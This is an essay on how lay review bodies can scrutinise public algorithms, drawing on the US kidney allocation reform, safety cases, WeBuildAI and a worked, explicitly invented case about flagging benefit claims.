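Seattle's surveillance ordinance, passed in 2017, requires city departments to write an impact report before the council votes on a technology such as a licence-plate reader. The reports follow a long questionnaire and reprint the public's comments, and some run to hundreds of pages. Reprinting every comment respects the people who wrote them, but a councillor looking for the data-sharing rules has to search the whole report. San Diego adopted a similar ordinance in 2022 and had to document hundreds of technologies in reports that a volunteer board would read.

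National governments have the same problem. Caputo describes how a recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number. The agency introduced the rule with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. He calls the cumulative burden of delay, cost and defensive documentation a "scrutability tax". An agency has good reason to write defensively if opponents can sue over an omission but not over length.

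A page limit alone would leave that incentive in place, so the housing law should also protect staff who keep to the limit. Nobody should be able to overturn an order merely because a document was missing from the package, if the index listed it and members could have asked for it. Seattle's remedy is also worth copying. The city now produces a condensed overview of each report, and the technology may be used only as the policies in that overview allow, so a councillor who reads nothing else has still read the rules she is voting on.

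Caputo hopes that AI will make long records easier to use by translating technical material and letting courts and the public ask questions about large files cheaply, though he notes that this would need testing in each field. A review body could reasonably use such a tool to search the index. The agency or its vendor should not supply the tool, and staff should check every figure it produces against the original record, because a fluent summary is just as convincing when it is wrong.

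### Packages written to persuade

A short, readable evidence package can still mislead if its author set out to prove a point. Engineers have long seen this in safety cases, which operators of dangerous equipment write to show that it is safe enough to use. British military standards define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The broader term "assurance case" also covers claims about security or fairness.

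In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear when it presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, which led people to see the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

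He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them succinct, accessible and easy to understand. He also wanted the people who operate the equipment to write them, instead of outsourcing the job. Having operators write the cases makes sense when an operator is trying to understand its own risks, but it suits a review body less well because the housing agency has a stake in what they conclude.

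Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The housing body's analyst could follow her advice by looking for the strongest evidence that the score treats seasonal workers unfairly before considering the agency's reply.

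The assurance case format is still useful because it links each claim to its evidence, so members can see which claims are supported only by the agency's own statements. Any independent expert should list the documents they read. The first page should state how many questions staff could not answer, with a reference to each, so that members know about the gaps before they read the argument.

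## How the United States rewrote its kidney allocation formula

When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, a national computer system ranks the patients who could receive it. Between 2004 and 2014, doctors, patients and officials argued about what the ranking should achieve, and then replaced the formula behind it. Few changes to an algorithm's objective are so fully documented in public.

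About 92,700 people were waiting for a kidney in July 2012, while surgeons transplanted roughly 11,000 kidneys from dead donors a year. No formula could close that gap, so a rule that helped one group of patients left fewer kidneys for others.

David Robinson, who trained in law, is the main historian of this episode and wrote the book *Voices in the Code* about it. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he studied the policy papers and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee that designed the new system. His account is sympathetic and relies on insiders, but the official papers confirm much of it and correct it in places.

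### Who decided, and how binding each step was

American doctors had asked laypeople to ration kidney treatment before. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than they could treat. He let a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker choose among the patients doctors considered eligible. Robinson describes the backlash when the public found out in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men who supported families. Laypeople kept a role in later arrangements, but helped write general rules instead of choosing between named patients.

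Congress created the present arrangement in 1984 with the National Organ Transplant Act. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules. The nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the network and its matching software under a federal contract. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the results and simulates proposed changes.

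| Who | Role in the new formula | Force of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums and written comments | Criticised each draft | Advisory, though the Act guarantees a chance to comment |
| Kidney Transplantation Committee | Designed the options and chose one | A recommendation to the board |
| OPTN's board | Approved the formula in June 2013 | Binding on the organisations that offer kidneys to patients |
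| Secretary of Health and Human Services | Oversees the network and hears appeals | Can require changes to its policies |
| Federal courts | Decide whether a policy is lawful | Bind everyone above |

The bylaws that Robinson cites reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for patients, donors and their relatives. These members vote on the rules, but the other members can outvote them. The formula leaves one decision to doctors at the patient's hospital, who can refuse any kidney offered.

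### Three objectives

By 2003 the system ranked patients mainly by waiting time. This was easy to defend as fair, but it often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient who would die while it still worked. Young patients received kidneys from old donors, outlived the organs and needed another transplant.

Doctors who wanted to avoid this waste proposed to maximise the years of life gained from transplants. Robinson says many of them thought a year of life was worth the same whoever lived it. But younger and healthier patients gain the most years, and people with good medical care tend to be healthier when their kidneys fail.

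Another aim was to help patients who are hard to match. Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave people with antibodies that attack most donated kidneys. A patient's calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA) score is roughly the percentage of donors whose kidneys the patient cannot accept. In 2010, patients with a score of zero received about 17 compatible offers a year, according to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012). Those with a score of 100 received 0.09, or about one every 11 years.

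Earlier rules had given far more weight to how closely the donor's tissue matched the patient's. Robinson explains in a conversation with Rosenblat at the research institute Data & Society that this tended to match people of the same race. Black Americans suffer kidney failure at about three times the rate of white Americans, while donors resemble the general population, so the rule put Black patients at a disadvantage. The network had reduced the weight given to tissue matching as better drugs made close matches less important.

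### The life-years proposal

The first plan ranked patients partly by "life years from transplant", or LYFT, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) combined it with years already spent on dialysis and a measure of the kidney's quality. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis give the formula in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013). Apart from a small bonus for patients who were hard to match, it was:

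score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × L + (0.8 × D + 0.2) × T

L is the life-years a patient would gain from a transplant, T is the years spent on dialysis, and D runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. Suppose a 30-year-old would gain ten years and has spent two on dialysis, while a 60-year-old would gain four and has spent seven. For a very good kidney (D = 0.1), the younger patient scores 7.8 and the older one 4.8. For a poor kidney (D = 0.9), the scores are 2.6 and 6.8. The formula gave less weight to life-years gained and more to time on dialysis as kidney quality fell.

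In February 2007, hundreds of people met in Dallas to discuss the idea and saw a chart of how it would redistribute kidneys by age. In a panel transcribed in *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), Robinson said the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 percent, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker that day without a medical degree or a doctorate. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had looked after himself for decades and ran marathons, and he argued that the plan would punish him for staying healthy until middle age.

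Robinson says in the Data & Society talk that the network abandoned the plan after this meeting. But OPTN's papers show that the network circulated a life-years plan for comment in September 2008 and debated it at another forum in St Louis in January 2009. They also give a different reason for dropping it: a patient's rank could change sharply from one kidney to the next, and hospitals feared they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Grawe's speech was probably one of many objections and did not settle the matter on its own.

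### Age matching and the law

The committee then considered matching patients to donors within 15 years of their own age. This was much simpler than the life-years plan and would have given older patients far more transplants. A version that Robinson calls "20/80" reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest by age.

The committee published the idea of age matching in February 2011. In August it received feedback that this would breach the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, by using age as an arbitrary dividing line. After consulting lawyers, the committee dropped the idea because people might perceive it as discrimination, and no court ever ruled on whether it would have breached the Act.

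The legal objection to age matching was more about how the rule used age than about its effect on older patients. Older patients would have lost many more transplants under the life-years plan than under age matching, but that plan used age only as one factor in a medical prediction. The rule that replaced age matching uses age in the same way.

### The compromise and its scoring rules

The final version applies longevity matching only to the best fifth of kidneys. It rates each kidney on a scale called the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), using ten facts about the donor, such as age, diabetes and cause of death. A kidney with a KDPI of 20 percent has a higher risk of failure than kidneys from 20 percent of donors.

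Adult patients get an estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS) score, in which a lower figure means a longer expected life. For someone without diabetes, the formula is:

0.047 × (years of age above 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if they have had a transplant + 0.130 if they have not started dialysis

Patients with diabetes start with a large penalty, and the other factors count for less in their scores. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.305 and ranks at 18 percent nationally, just inside the top fifth. A 40-year-old with five years on dialysis scores 1.269 and ranks at 17 percent. Five years on dialysis therefore count almost as much against a patient as being ten years older.

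The committee knew the score was a rough guide. Given two patients, the score correctly predicts which one will live longer about 69 percent of the time. A model with every available factor was right only 71 percent of the time, so the committee kept the four factors that hospitals could record objectively. Because the score could not reliably rank similar patients, the committee used it only to divide patients into two groups.

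For a kidney in the best fifth, the software works down this list, shortened here:

1. Patients with a CPRA of 98 or more. Those at 100 have priority nationwide, those at 99 within their region and those at 98 locally.
2. Patients in the top fifth for expected survival whose tissue matches the donor's perfectly.
3. People who have donated an organ themselves.
4. Local children.
5. Local adults in the top fifth for expected survival.
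6. Other local patients, then patients further away.

Points rank the patients within each group, and most of them still come from waiting:

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Each year of waiting | 1 |
| CPRA of 50–59 | 0.48 |
| CPRA of 80–84 | 2.46 |
| CPRA of 95 | 10.82 |
| CPRA of 98 | 24.40 |
| CPRA of 100 | 202.10 |
| Having donated an organ | 4 |
| Close tissue match | Up to 2 |

The old system gave four points to everyone with a CPRA of 80 or more and none to anyone below. As a result, patients just above 80 received transplants at more than twice the rate of patients with no antibodies. The committee derived the new scale from how often patients at each CPRA level received offers.

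Waiting time now includes any period on dialysis before a patient joined the list. Under the old rule, if two people started dialysis on the same day but one was referred three years before the other, that person would be three points ahead. This most disadvantaged patients with poorer access to care, who were often from ethnic minorities.

### The evidence before the vote

The committee reviewed more than 50 simulations. *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States* (Israni, Salkowski and colleagues, 2014) describes how the final simulations worked. The software took the real patients and donors of 2010 and released the kidneys one at a time. For each kidney, it listed compatible patients in the order set by the rules under test. It estimated whether each offer would be accepted, based on hospitals' behaviour in 2010, and predicted how long the recipient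 would live and the kidney would function. The analysts ran each set of rules ten times, with the kidneys arriving in a different order each time.

John Friedewald, the transplant doctor who chaired the committee, showed the board five options side by side in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013).

| Option | Predicted extra life-years per year | Transplants going to people over 50 |
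|---|---|---|
| Life-years ranking with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life-years ranking | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching with longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for the best fifth (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

This table is a good example of evidence a layperson can use. It shows how much older patients, who made up 63 percent of the waiting list, would lose with each step towards efficiency. In OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), the committee considers it fair to give up about a quarter of the possible life-years to keep that 52 percent.

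Analysts obtained the 8,380 in the life-years column by multiplying the number of transplants by the median life expectancy after a transplant, under the old rules and the new, and taking the difference. Part of that increase comes from choosing younger recipients, who also live longer on dialysis. The same paper estimates that the median benefit over remaining on the waiting list would rise from 5.01 to 5.27 years per transplant, which multiplied in the same way gives a gain of only about 2,100 years. Both figures are legitimate, but a board member who saw only the larger one could easily have taken it for the extra life that the new rules would create.

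Israni and colleagues also predicted who would receive kidneys:

| Share of transplants | Old rules, simulated | New rules, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged under 18 | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Aged 18–34 | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| Aged 35–49 | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41.1% | 37.0% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| African American | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Hispanic | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| White | 44.3% | 42.9% |

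The simulations had important gaps. They assumed that hospitals would accept and refuse the same kinds of kidney as before, covered a single year, and could not predict results for a particular hospital or area. They also favoured ideas that the committee had already adopted. When a rival plan appeared in 2012, Friedewald replied in an email, reproduced in *Public comment sought on proposed revisions to deceased* (2012), that the committee had simulated over 50 methods and nobody had yet simulated this one. His point was reasonable, but an outsider could not easily have had a plan simulated without access to the registry's analysts.

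### What public comment changed

The final proposal drew 225 responses through the network's website, of which 121 were in favour and 96 against. Nine of the network's 11 regions supported it, one wanted amendments and one opposed it. Forty-three of the objections concerned older patients, and 29 mentioned polycystic kidney disease, which Grawe had.

The committee answered that age was only one factor, and that a healthy 50-year-old could still qualify for the best kidneys. That was true, but few candidates around that age would. In Friedewald's own slides, almost 97 percent of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, compared with 10 percent of those aged 46 to 55 and none of the roughly 45,700 who were 56 or older.

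The committee noted that patients with polycystic kidney disease had received 830 transplants in 2010 and would receive the same number under the new rules. But the simulation of the old rules had given them 910, so transplants for these patients fell by 9 percent between the two simulations. The committee left the survival score unchanged.

Comments did change some details. Hospitals had objected to asking every patient for the highest KDPI they would accept, so the committee required special consent only for kidneys with a KDPI above 85 percent. It refused to cap the credit for earlier dialysis after data showed that a cap would harm minority patients most. By this stage, the public could correct the design but had little chance of changing its objective. It had a much better chance at the forums of 2007 and 2009.

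### Predictions and results

The new system began on 4 December 2014. *Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System* (Massie et al., 2016) compared the system's first nine months with the two years before. The simulation counted transplants, while Massie's team measured rates among waiting patients, so the columns below are only roughly comparable.

| | Israni's simulation | First nine months |
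|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 51% more transplants (ages 18–34) | Rate up 47% (ages 18–40) |
| Older patients | 9% fewer at 50–64, 13% fewer at 65 and over | Rate down 7% at 51–60, 10% over 70 |
| Black patients | 4% more transplants | Rate up 19% |
| Kidneys sent outside the local area | From 15% to 17% | From 22% to 32% |

The predictions for age were close. The gain for Black patients was much larger than predicted, and a graph from Robinson's talk shows the gap between racial groups narrowing considerably after 2014. Some of this gain was probably temporary, since people with years of uncredited dialysis moved up the list all at once. Some of the increase for patients with a CPRA of 100, whose share of transplants rose from 1 to 10 percent, was probably temporary too.

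The simulation was badly wrong about transport, and its results for the old rules had given warning of this. They put the share of kidneys leaving their local area at 15 percent, when the real figure for 2010 was 20 percent. The share of recipients who needed dialysis in the week after surgery rose from 25 to 30 percent, and longer journeys may help to explain the increase.

The committee had also hoped that fewer kidneys would go to waste. But hospitals and procurement organisations discarded more than a quarter of recovered kidneys by 2022, up from just under a fifth in 2014, according to the registry's annual reports. Part of this increase came from other changes, including the recovery of more kidneys from older donors. Nobody can observe the 8,380 life-years directly, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived under the old rules.

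### Geography, settled by a lawsuit

Throughout the decade of debate, the software offered kidneys first to patients in the donor's own zone, one of dozens with arbitrary borders. When the registry later compared factors that should not affect a patient's chances, the zone mattered more than education, age or ethnicity. Robinson found hardly any discussion of the zones in thousands of pages of material.

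In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, went to court. Lungs donated in nearby New Jersey could go to less urgent patients because those patients lived on the donor's side of a zone border. Within a week, under pressure from the court, the network replaced the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital.

Kidneys took much longer. The network consulted on OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region in Kidney Allocation Policy* (2019) and began using circles of 250 nautical miles in March 2021. A paper from OPTN (2019) describes the circle as a hard boundary, so a patient just outside it still ranks behind everyone in the same group who is inside it. The change also moved children and people who had donated an organ up the list.

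### Race in the kidney-function estimate

Patients not on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, a widely used formula multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 therefore scored about 21 and could not start accumulating time. The committee had spent months working on how to count waiting time but had not corrected this.

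The board banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023, hospitals had to search their records for Black patients whose listing those estimates had delayed, and apply to restore their lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging two years each. Two years of waiting time add two points to a patient's score, almost as many as a CPRA of 80. The credit could not help patients who had already died or had never joined the list.

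The donor score had a similar problem. It treated a Black donor's kidney as about 20 percent more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one until the network removed race from the score in 2024.

### Continuous distribution

The network next plans to replace the ordered groups with a single score, described in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. The score would combine all the factors that now sort patients into groups, including distance, antibodies and expected survival. A patient 251 miles away would score a fraction of a point lower than one 249 miles away, instead of dropping behind hundreds of people. The network introduced such a score for lungs in March 2023.

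A single score makes the objective unusually explicit, because somebody has to decide how many points to give for being a child and how many for ten years of waiting. Analysts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a tool that shows the kidney committee how changing each weight would alter the results. The committee used it to choose several versions of the score for the registry to simulate. OPTN was still consulting on the plan in January 2025, more than three years after it began.

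Meanwhile, the organisations that place organs were increasingly bypassing the ranking, often because they feared that a kidney would spoil before anyone accepted it. In *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (2025), the New York Times found that these organisations had skipped patients in nearly 20 percent of transplants from dead donors in 2024, counting all organs. Even an objective that a board has chosen carefully has limited effect if staff under time pressure can set the ranking aside.

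### Robinson's lessons and their limits

Robinson draws six lessons from the episode, according to Hendrix. The most useful is that an algorithm focuses attention on whatever its designers can adjust. People argued for years about the balance between age and benefit, but paid little attention to the zones or to who joins the waiting list. Hospitals risk closure if too many of their transplants fail, so they hesitate to list patients who may struggle to attend check-ups. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." A review body for the housing score could make the same mistake if it debates thresholds and overlooks eligible people who never apply.

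Robinson also concludes that people need shared analysis before they can argue usefully. The registry produced one set of forecasts for everyone, so patients' groups did not have to hire statisticians. This lesson has the strongest support, since the age chart in Dallas let a traffic engineer challenge a room of specialists on the main point. Robinson adds that numbers can act as a "moral anesthetic", because it is easier to say that one patient has more points than to admit that the rules let another go without a kidney.

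His claim that taking part changes people's opinions is harder to judge. He describes the outcome as acquiescence rather than consensus, and says people were "worn down" until they accepted a compromise. His interviews don't include those who gave up or died. The 96 hostile comments also suggest that people outside the room had not changed their minds along with those inside, which was Lafont's worry about deliberation.

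Robinson does not think the transplant network did much to help people attend its meetings, and patients who could fly to Dallas on a weekday were not typical of those on dialysis. The deliberation also took a decade. If the more cautious estimate is right, patients lost about 2,100 life-years for each year of delay.

Robinson's final lesson is that participation does not guarantee power, as Holman's lawsuit showed. The conditions were also unusually favourable to participation. Because selling a kidney is illegal, the system depends on the public's willingness to donate, which gave the network a strong reason to be open. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, and some activists' own doctors sat on the committees. Housing-benefit claimants, by contrast, rarely know the people who design the score, and they would keep filing claims even if they had little trust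 in the agency.

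## From evidence to a written order: a worked example

Once members have read the evidence package, they have to turn it into an instruction that the agency can carry out and a court could uphold. For a question like irregular pay, two evening sessions, a week apart, should be enough, with the vote at the end of the second.

### The meeting, step by step

1. Members agree the question. "Is the score biased?" could occupy them for months, while "Should the agency limit how often it investigates blameless people with irregular pay?" has an answer that they can put in an order. They can also add options to the staff's list. In San Francisco, families rank the schools they want but have little chance to contest how the school district's algorithm assigns places. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) calls the result a "facade of democracy".
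2. The agency and its critics speak for equal time. The agency goes first, so that the critics have something definite to answer, and gets a short reply. Critics can attack the purpose of the system as well as its error rates. In the pilots run by Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, participants without technical expertise in AI did this well, and raised risks that a technical audit alone would miss, such as criminalising homelessness.
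3. Members take the test of understanding before the options come up, while staff still have time to rewrite a confusing page. The researchers behind *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) also put preparation first. They took municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups through three introductory stages before the participants mapped a municipal system together.
4. Members compare the options, after the agency's managers and the vendor have left the room. Each member first writes down a preference and a reason, so that one confident speaker cannot set the direction for everyone. The group then discusses one consequence at a time and asks who gains and who loses under each option.
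5. They vote a week later. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, recommend "meaningful frictions" when groups deliberate with the help of AI, meaning deliberate interruptions that slow people down and bring assumptions to the surface. A week's delay is a simple version that needs no software. An order requires the votes of eight of the 15 members, however many attend.
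6. They write the reasons and dissents. The majority approves the exact wording of the order, because people who agree on a principle often find that they disagree about a number. Anyone who voted against it can add a page. A good dissent shows the next review what to look for, and shows an appeal judge which arguments the majority heard and rejected.

### Breaches and value choices

Some complaints don't need all 15 members. If someone complains that the agency broke an existing rule, for example by using a data field that an earlier order banned, a panel of three can compare the rule with the logs and settle the matter within days. Three members are enough because careful people reading the same record should reach the same answer. But they could easily disagree about how many honest people the agency may investigate for each error it finds, so all 15 members should decide that.

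Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what a reviewer gains and loses under narrow and broad powers. Two small language models reviewed another model's choice among seven alternatives. The correct choice was the one with the greatest overall benefit among those that satisfied a fixed rule. Ali applied the same reviews under both powers. Under broad power, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under narrow power, it did so only if the reviewer correctly documented a breach of the rule and recommended an alternative that complied.

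In the first set of tasks, both reviewers replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones when they had broad power, and none when they had narrow power. The second set involved choosing public projects within a budget. When the original choice obeyed the rule but was not the best available, reviewers found the best one more often with broad power than with narrow power, by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Ali points out that the direction of these effects follows from the regimes, since a reviewer who can only correct breaches can never improve a lawful but mediocre choice. The experiment therefore established only the size of the effects. Results from two small models working from tidy tables are also weak evidence about how people would behave.

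Ali suggests, without testing the idea, that a reviewer could have sole authority over verifiable breaches and send other changes to a further vote or a human. The housing body could divide its work this way. The panel could only order the agency back into compliance. If its members had to pick a number or weigh one group against another, they would have to pass the question on.

The panel is also limited by the quality of the rule it enforces. Ali warns that an incomplete rule can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably". For example, an agency may stay within a cap on wrongful investigations across all claimants while investigating one group far more often than another.

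### WeBuildAI

Researchers have tried letting the people affected by value choices write the rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that collects surplus food from shops and has volunteers deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and a single dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 donations in a day. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations, mainly because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

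The 23 participants came from the nonprofit's staff (three), recipient organisations (eight), volunteers (six) and donors (six). The work had five steps:

1. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. Software then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor.
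2. Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own rule by assigning points to the factors.
3. Fifteen participants compared the two versions as graphs, without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the one that the software had learned, and five the one they had written.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients. The researchers combined the rankings with the Borda rule, under which the last of *m* options gets no points, the one above it gets 1, and so on up to *m* − 1 for the first.
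5. A dispatcher saw the 12 recipients with the most points, along with how each group had ranked them, and made the final choice.

Nearly everyone thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average, participants gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each recipient organisation. The people who ate the food had no votes because, the researchers explain, they seldom know how the food reaches them and the nonprofit had no contact details for them.

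The team then replayed 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal shares, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients who received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

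The algorithm was therefore fairer and needed slightly shorter journeys. But the replay could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips, and Lee and colleagues left a field trial for later. They also compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and random selection. A rule written by one competent analyst might have done as well, so the figures do not show that participation produced the improvement.

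The evidence for what participants learned is better. Staff discovered that they disagreed with one another about poverty and organisation size. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Participants generally reported trusting the algorithm and the nonprofit more, although they were speaking to the researchers who had built the system. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

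The models also did not always predict the choices of the people they represented. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported that the food-rescue models predicted participants' choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. In the later test on new questions, the learned models' accuracy averaged 83 percent across 14 participants, and one model's was only 56 percent, barely better than chance.

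### Why a body should still deliberate

In WeBuildAI, answers depended on how the question was asked. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared individual recipients. Answers may also change from day to day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that researchers usually ask each person only once, which is reasonable only if the person would answer the same way later.

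Even if everyone answered consistently, some goals could not be inferred from choices about single cases, because they concern a rule as a whole. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) demonstrates this problem. Suppose two people need food, two parcels arrive, and you want each person to get one. Who should get the first parcel depends on who gets the second. If you have to choose without knowing that, your choice reveals nothing about your wish for equal shares. The paper proves that in cases like this, software that assumes each case stands alone will miss the goal entirely, however many questions it asks.

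WeBuildAI partly avoided this problem because participants could see how many donations each recipient had already received. A limit on the gap between two groups of benefit claimants would be harder to infer from choices between individual claims. Members would have to state the limit as a rule and see its effects on the whole caseload.

Later projects have moved in that direction. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, citizens vote on the weights in the allocation rule before it runs. In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) had university staff and students build models of past graduate admissions, then use them to discuss what was wrong with those decisions and how to make better ones. This is closer to a review body's work, since people use the models as evidence and make the decisions themselves. In *Participatory Algorithmic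 Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues tested ranking and paired comparisons in 25 interviews with shift workers to see whether scheduling software could take account of their well-being. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) names WeBuildAI's voting method as one possible way to govern AI systems that many contributors build together, but does not implement it.

### A constructed case: 20,000 benefit claims

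The city, people and figures in this case are invented. The city screens 20,000 benefit claims a year and investigates every claim that its score flags. Group A is 15,000 people with steady wages, and group B is 5,000 people whose pay varies from month to month. Five percent of the claims in each group contain an error, or 750 in group A and 250 in group B.

Claimants in group B have petitioned the review body. An existing rule allows the agency to investigate at most 10 percent of blameless people. The three-member panel checks the records and finds that the agency investigated 1,440 of 19,000 blameless people, or 7.6 percent. The agency has broken no rule, so the question goes to the whole body.

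Staff have rerun the year's claims under three alternatives:

- Option 1 adds a constraint. The share of blameless people investigated in group B may be at most 1.25 times the share in group A.
- Option 2 changes a data practice by dropping the field that measures how much a person's pay varies.
- Option 3 changes the objective from the chance of an error to the expected overpayment, which directs investigators to larger sums.

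| | No change | Option 1: limit the gap | Option 2: drop the field | Option 3: new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: flagged, and rightly | 1,200, 420 | 1,400, 455 | 1,300, 410 | 1,500, 350 |
| Group B: flagged, and rightly | 800, 140 | 450, 90 | 700, 115 | 500, 100 |
| Wrongly investigated in A | 780 (5.5%) | 945 (6.6%) | 890 (6.2%) | 1,150 (8.1%) |
| Wrongly investigated in B | 660 (13.9%) | 360 (7.6%) | 585 (12.3%) | 400 (8.4%) |
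| B's rate divided by A's | 2.54 | 1.14 | 1.97 | 1.04 |
| Total wrongly investigated | 1,440 | 1,305 | 1,475 | 1,550 |
| Errors caught, out of 1,000 | 560 | 545 | 525 | 450 |
| Share of errors caught in A and in B | 56%, 56% | 61%, 36% | 55%, 46% | 47%, 40% |
| Money found | €336,000 | €327,000 | €315,000 | €495,000 |

The percentage of people wrongly investigated is the share of blameless people in each group whom the agency investigates. Group A has 14,250 blameless people, and the agency now investigates 780 of them (1,200 flagged minus 420 with errors), or 5.5 percent. The money found is €600 per error caught, except under option 3, where it averages €1,100.

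No option is best on every measure. Leaving the score alone catches the most errors and wrongly investigates the fewest people in group A. Option 1 wrongly investigates the fewest people overall, while option 3 finds the most money and almost closes the gap between the groups. Option 2 is not the best on any measure, and option 1 does better on all three totals. However, option 2 spares 55 more people in group A from wrongful investigation than option 1, and catches 25 more errors in group B. The best argument for option 2 is that members might think it wrong to treat irregular pay as suspicious at all, whatever the figures in the table.

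The petitioners point out that both groups make errors equally often, so group B's higher rate of wrongful investigations does not come from making more mistakes. The score is less accurate for group B, where 17.5 percent of flags are right, compared with 35 percent in group A. A more accurate score for people with irregular pay might help group B without hurting anyone in group A, but nobody has built one yet, so it is not an option at this meeting.

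The agency argues for option 3, which would bring in €159,000 more than the present score. A member asks what it would cost the city to choose option 1 instead. Compared with option 3, option 1 would cost €168,000, but 245 fewer blameless people would face an investigation, which works out to about €690 for each person spared. The agency would also catch 95 more errors. Members disagree about whether this is worth the money, but they are now all judging the same trade-off.

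Compared with the present score, option 1 spares 300 blameless people in group B an investigation but investigates 165 more in group A. The city finds €9,000 less but carries out 150 fewer investigations, so it saves money overall if an investigation costs more than €60. The caseworkers on the body object that option 1 would catch only 90 of the 250 errors in group B, and that people whose overpayments go unnoticed may have to repay a larger debt later.

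### Counting the votes

Suppose seven members care most about sparing blameless people in group B and rank the options 1, 3, 2, no change. Five want the smallest gap between the groups and rank them 3, 1, 2, no change. The three caseworkers want to catch errors and rank them no change, 1, 2, 3.

Option 1 is the first choice of seven members, option 3 of five and no change of three, so none has the eight votes needed for a majority. When members vote on the options in pairs, however, option 1 beats option 3 by 10 votes to 5, no change by 12 to 3, and option 2 unanimously. A final vote to adopt option 1 should therefore pass.

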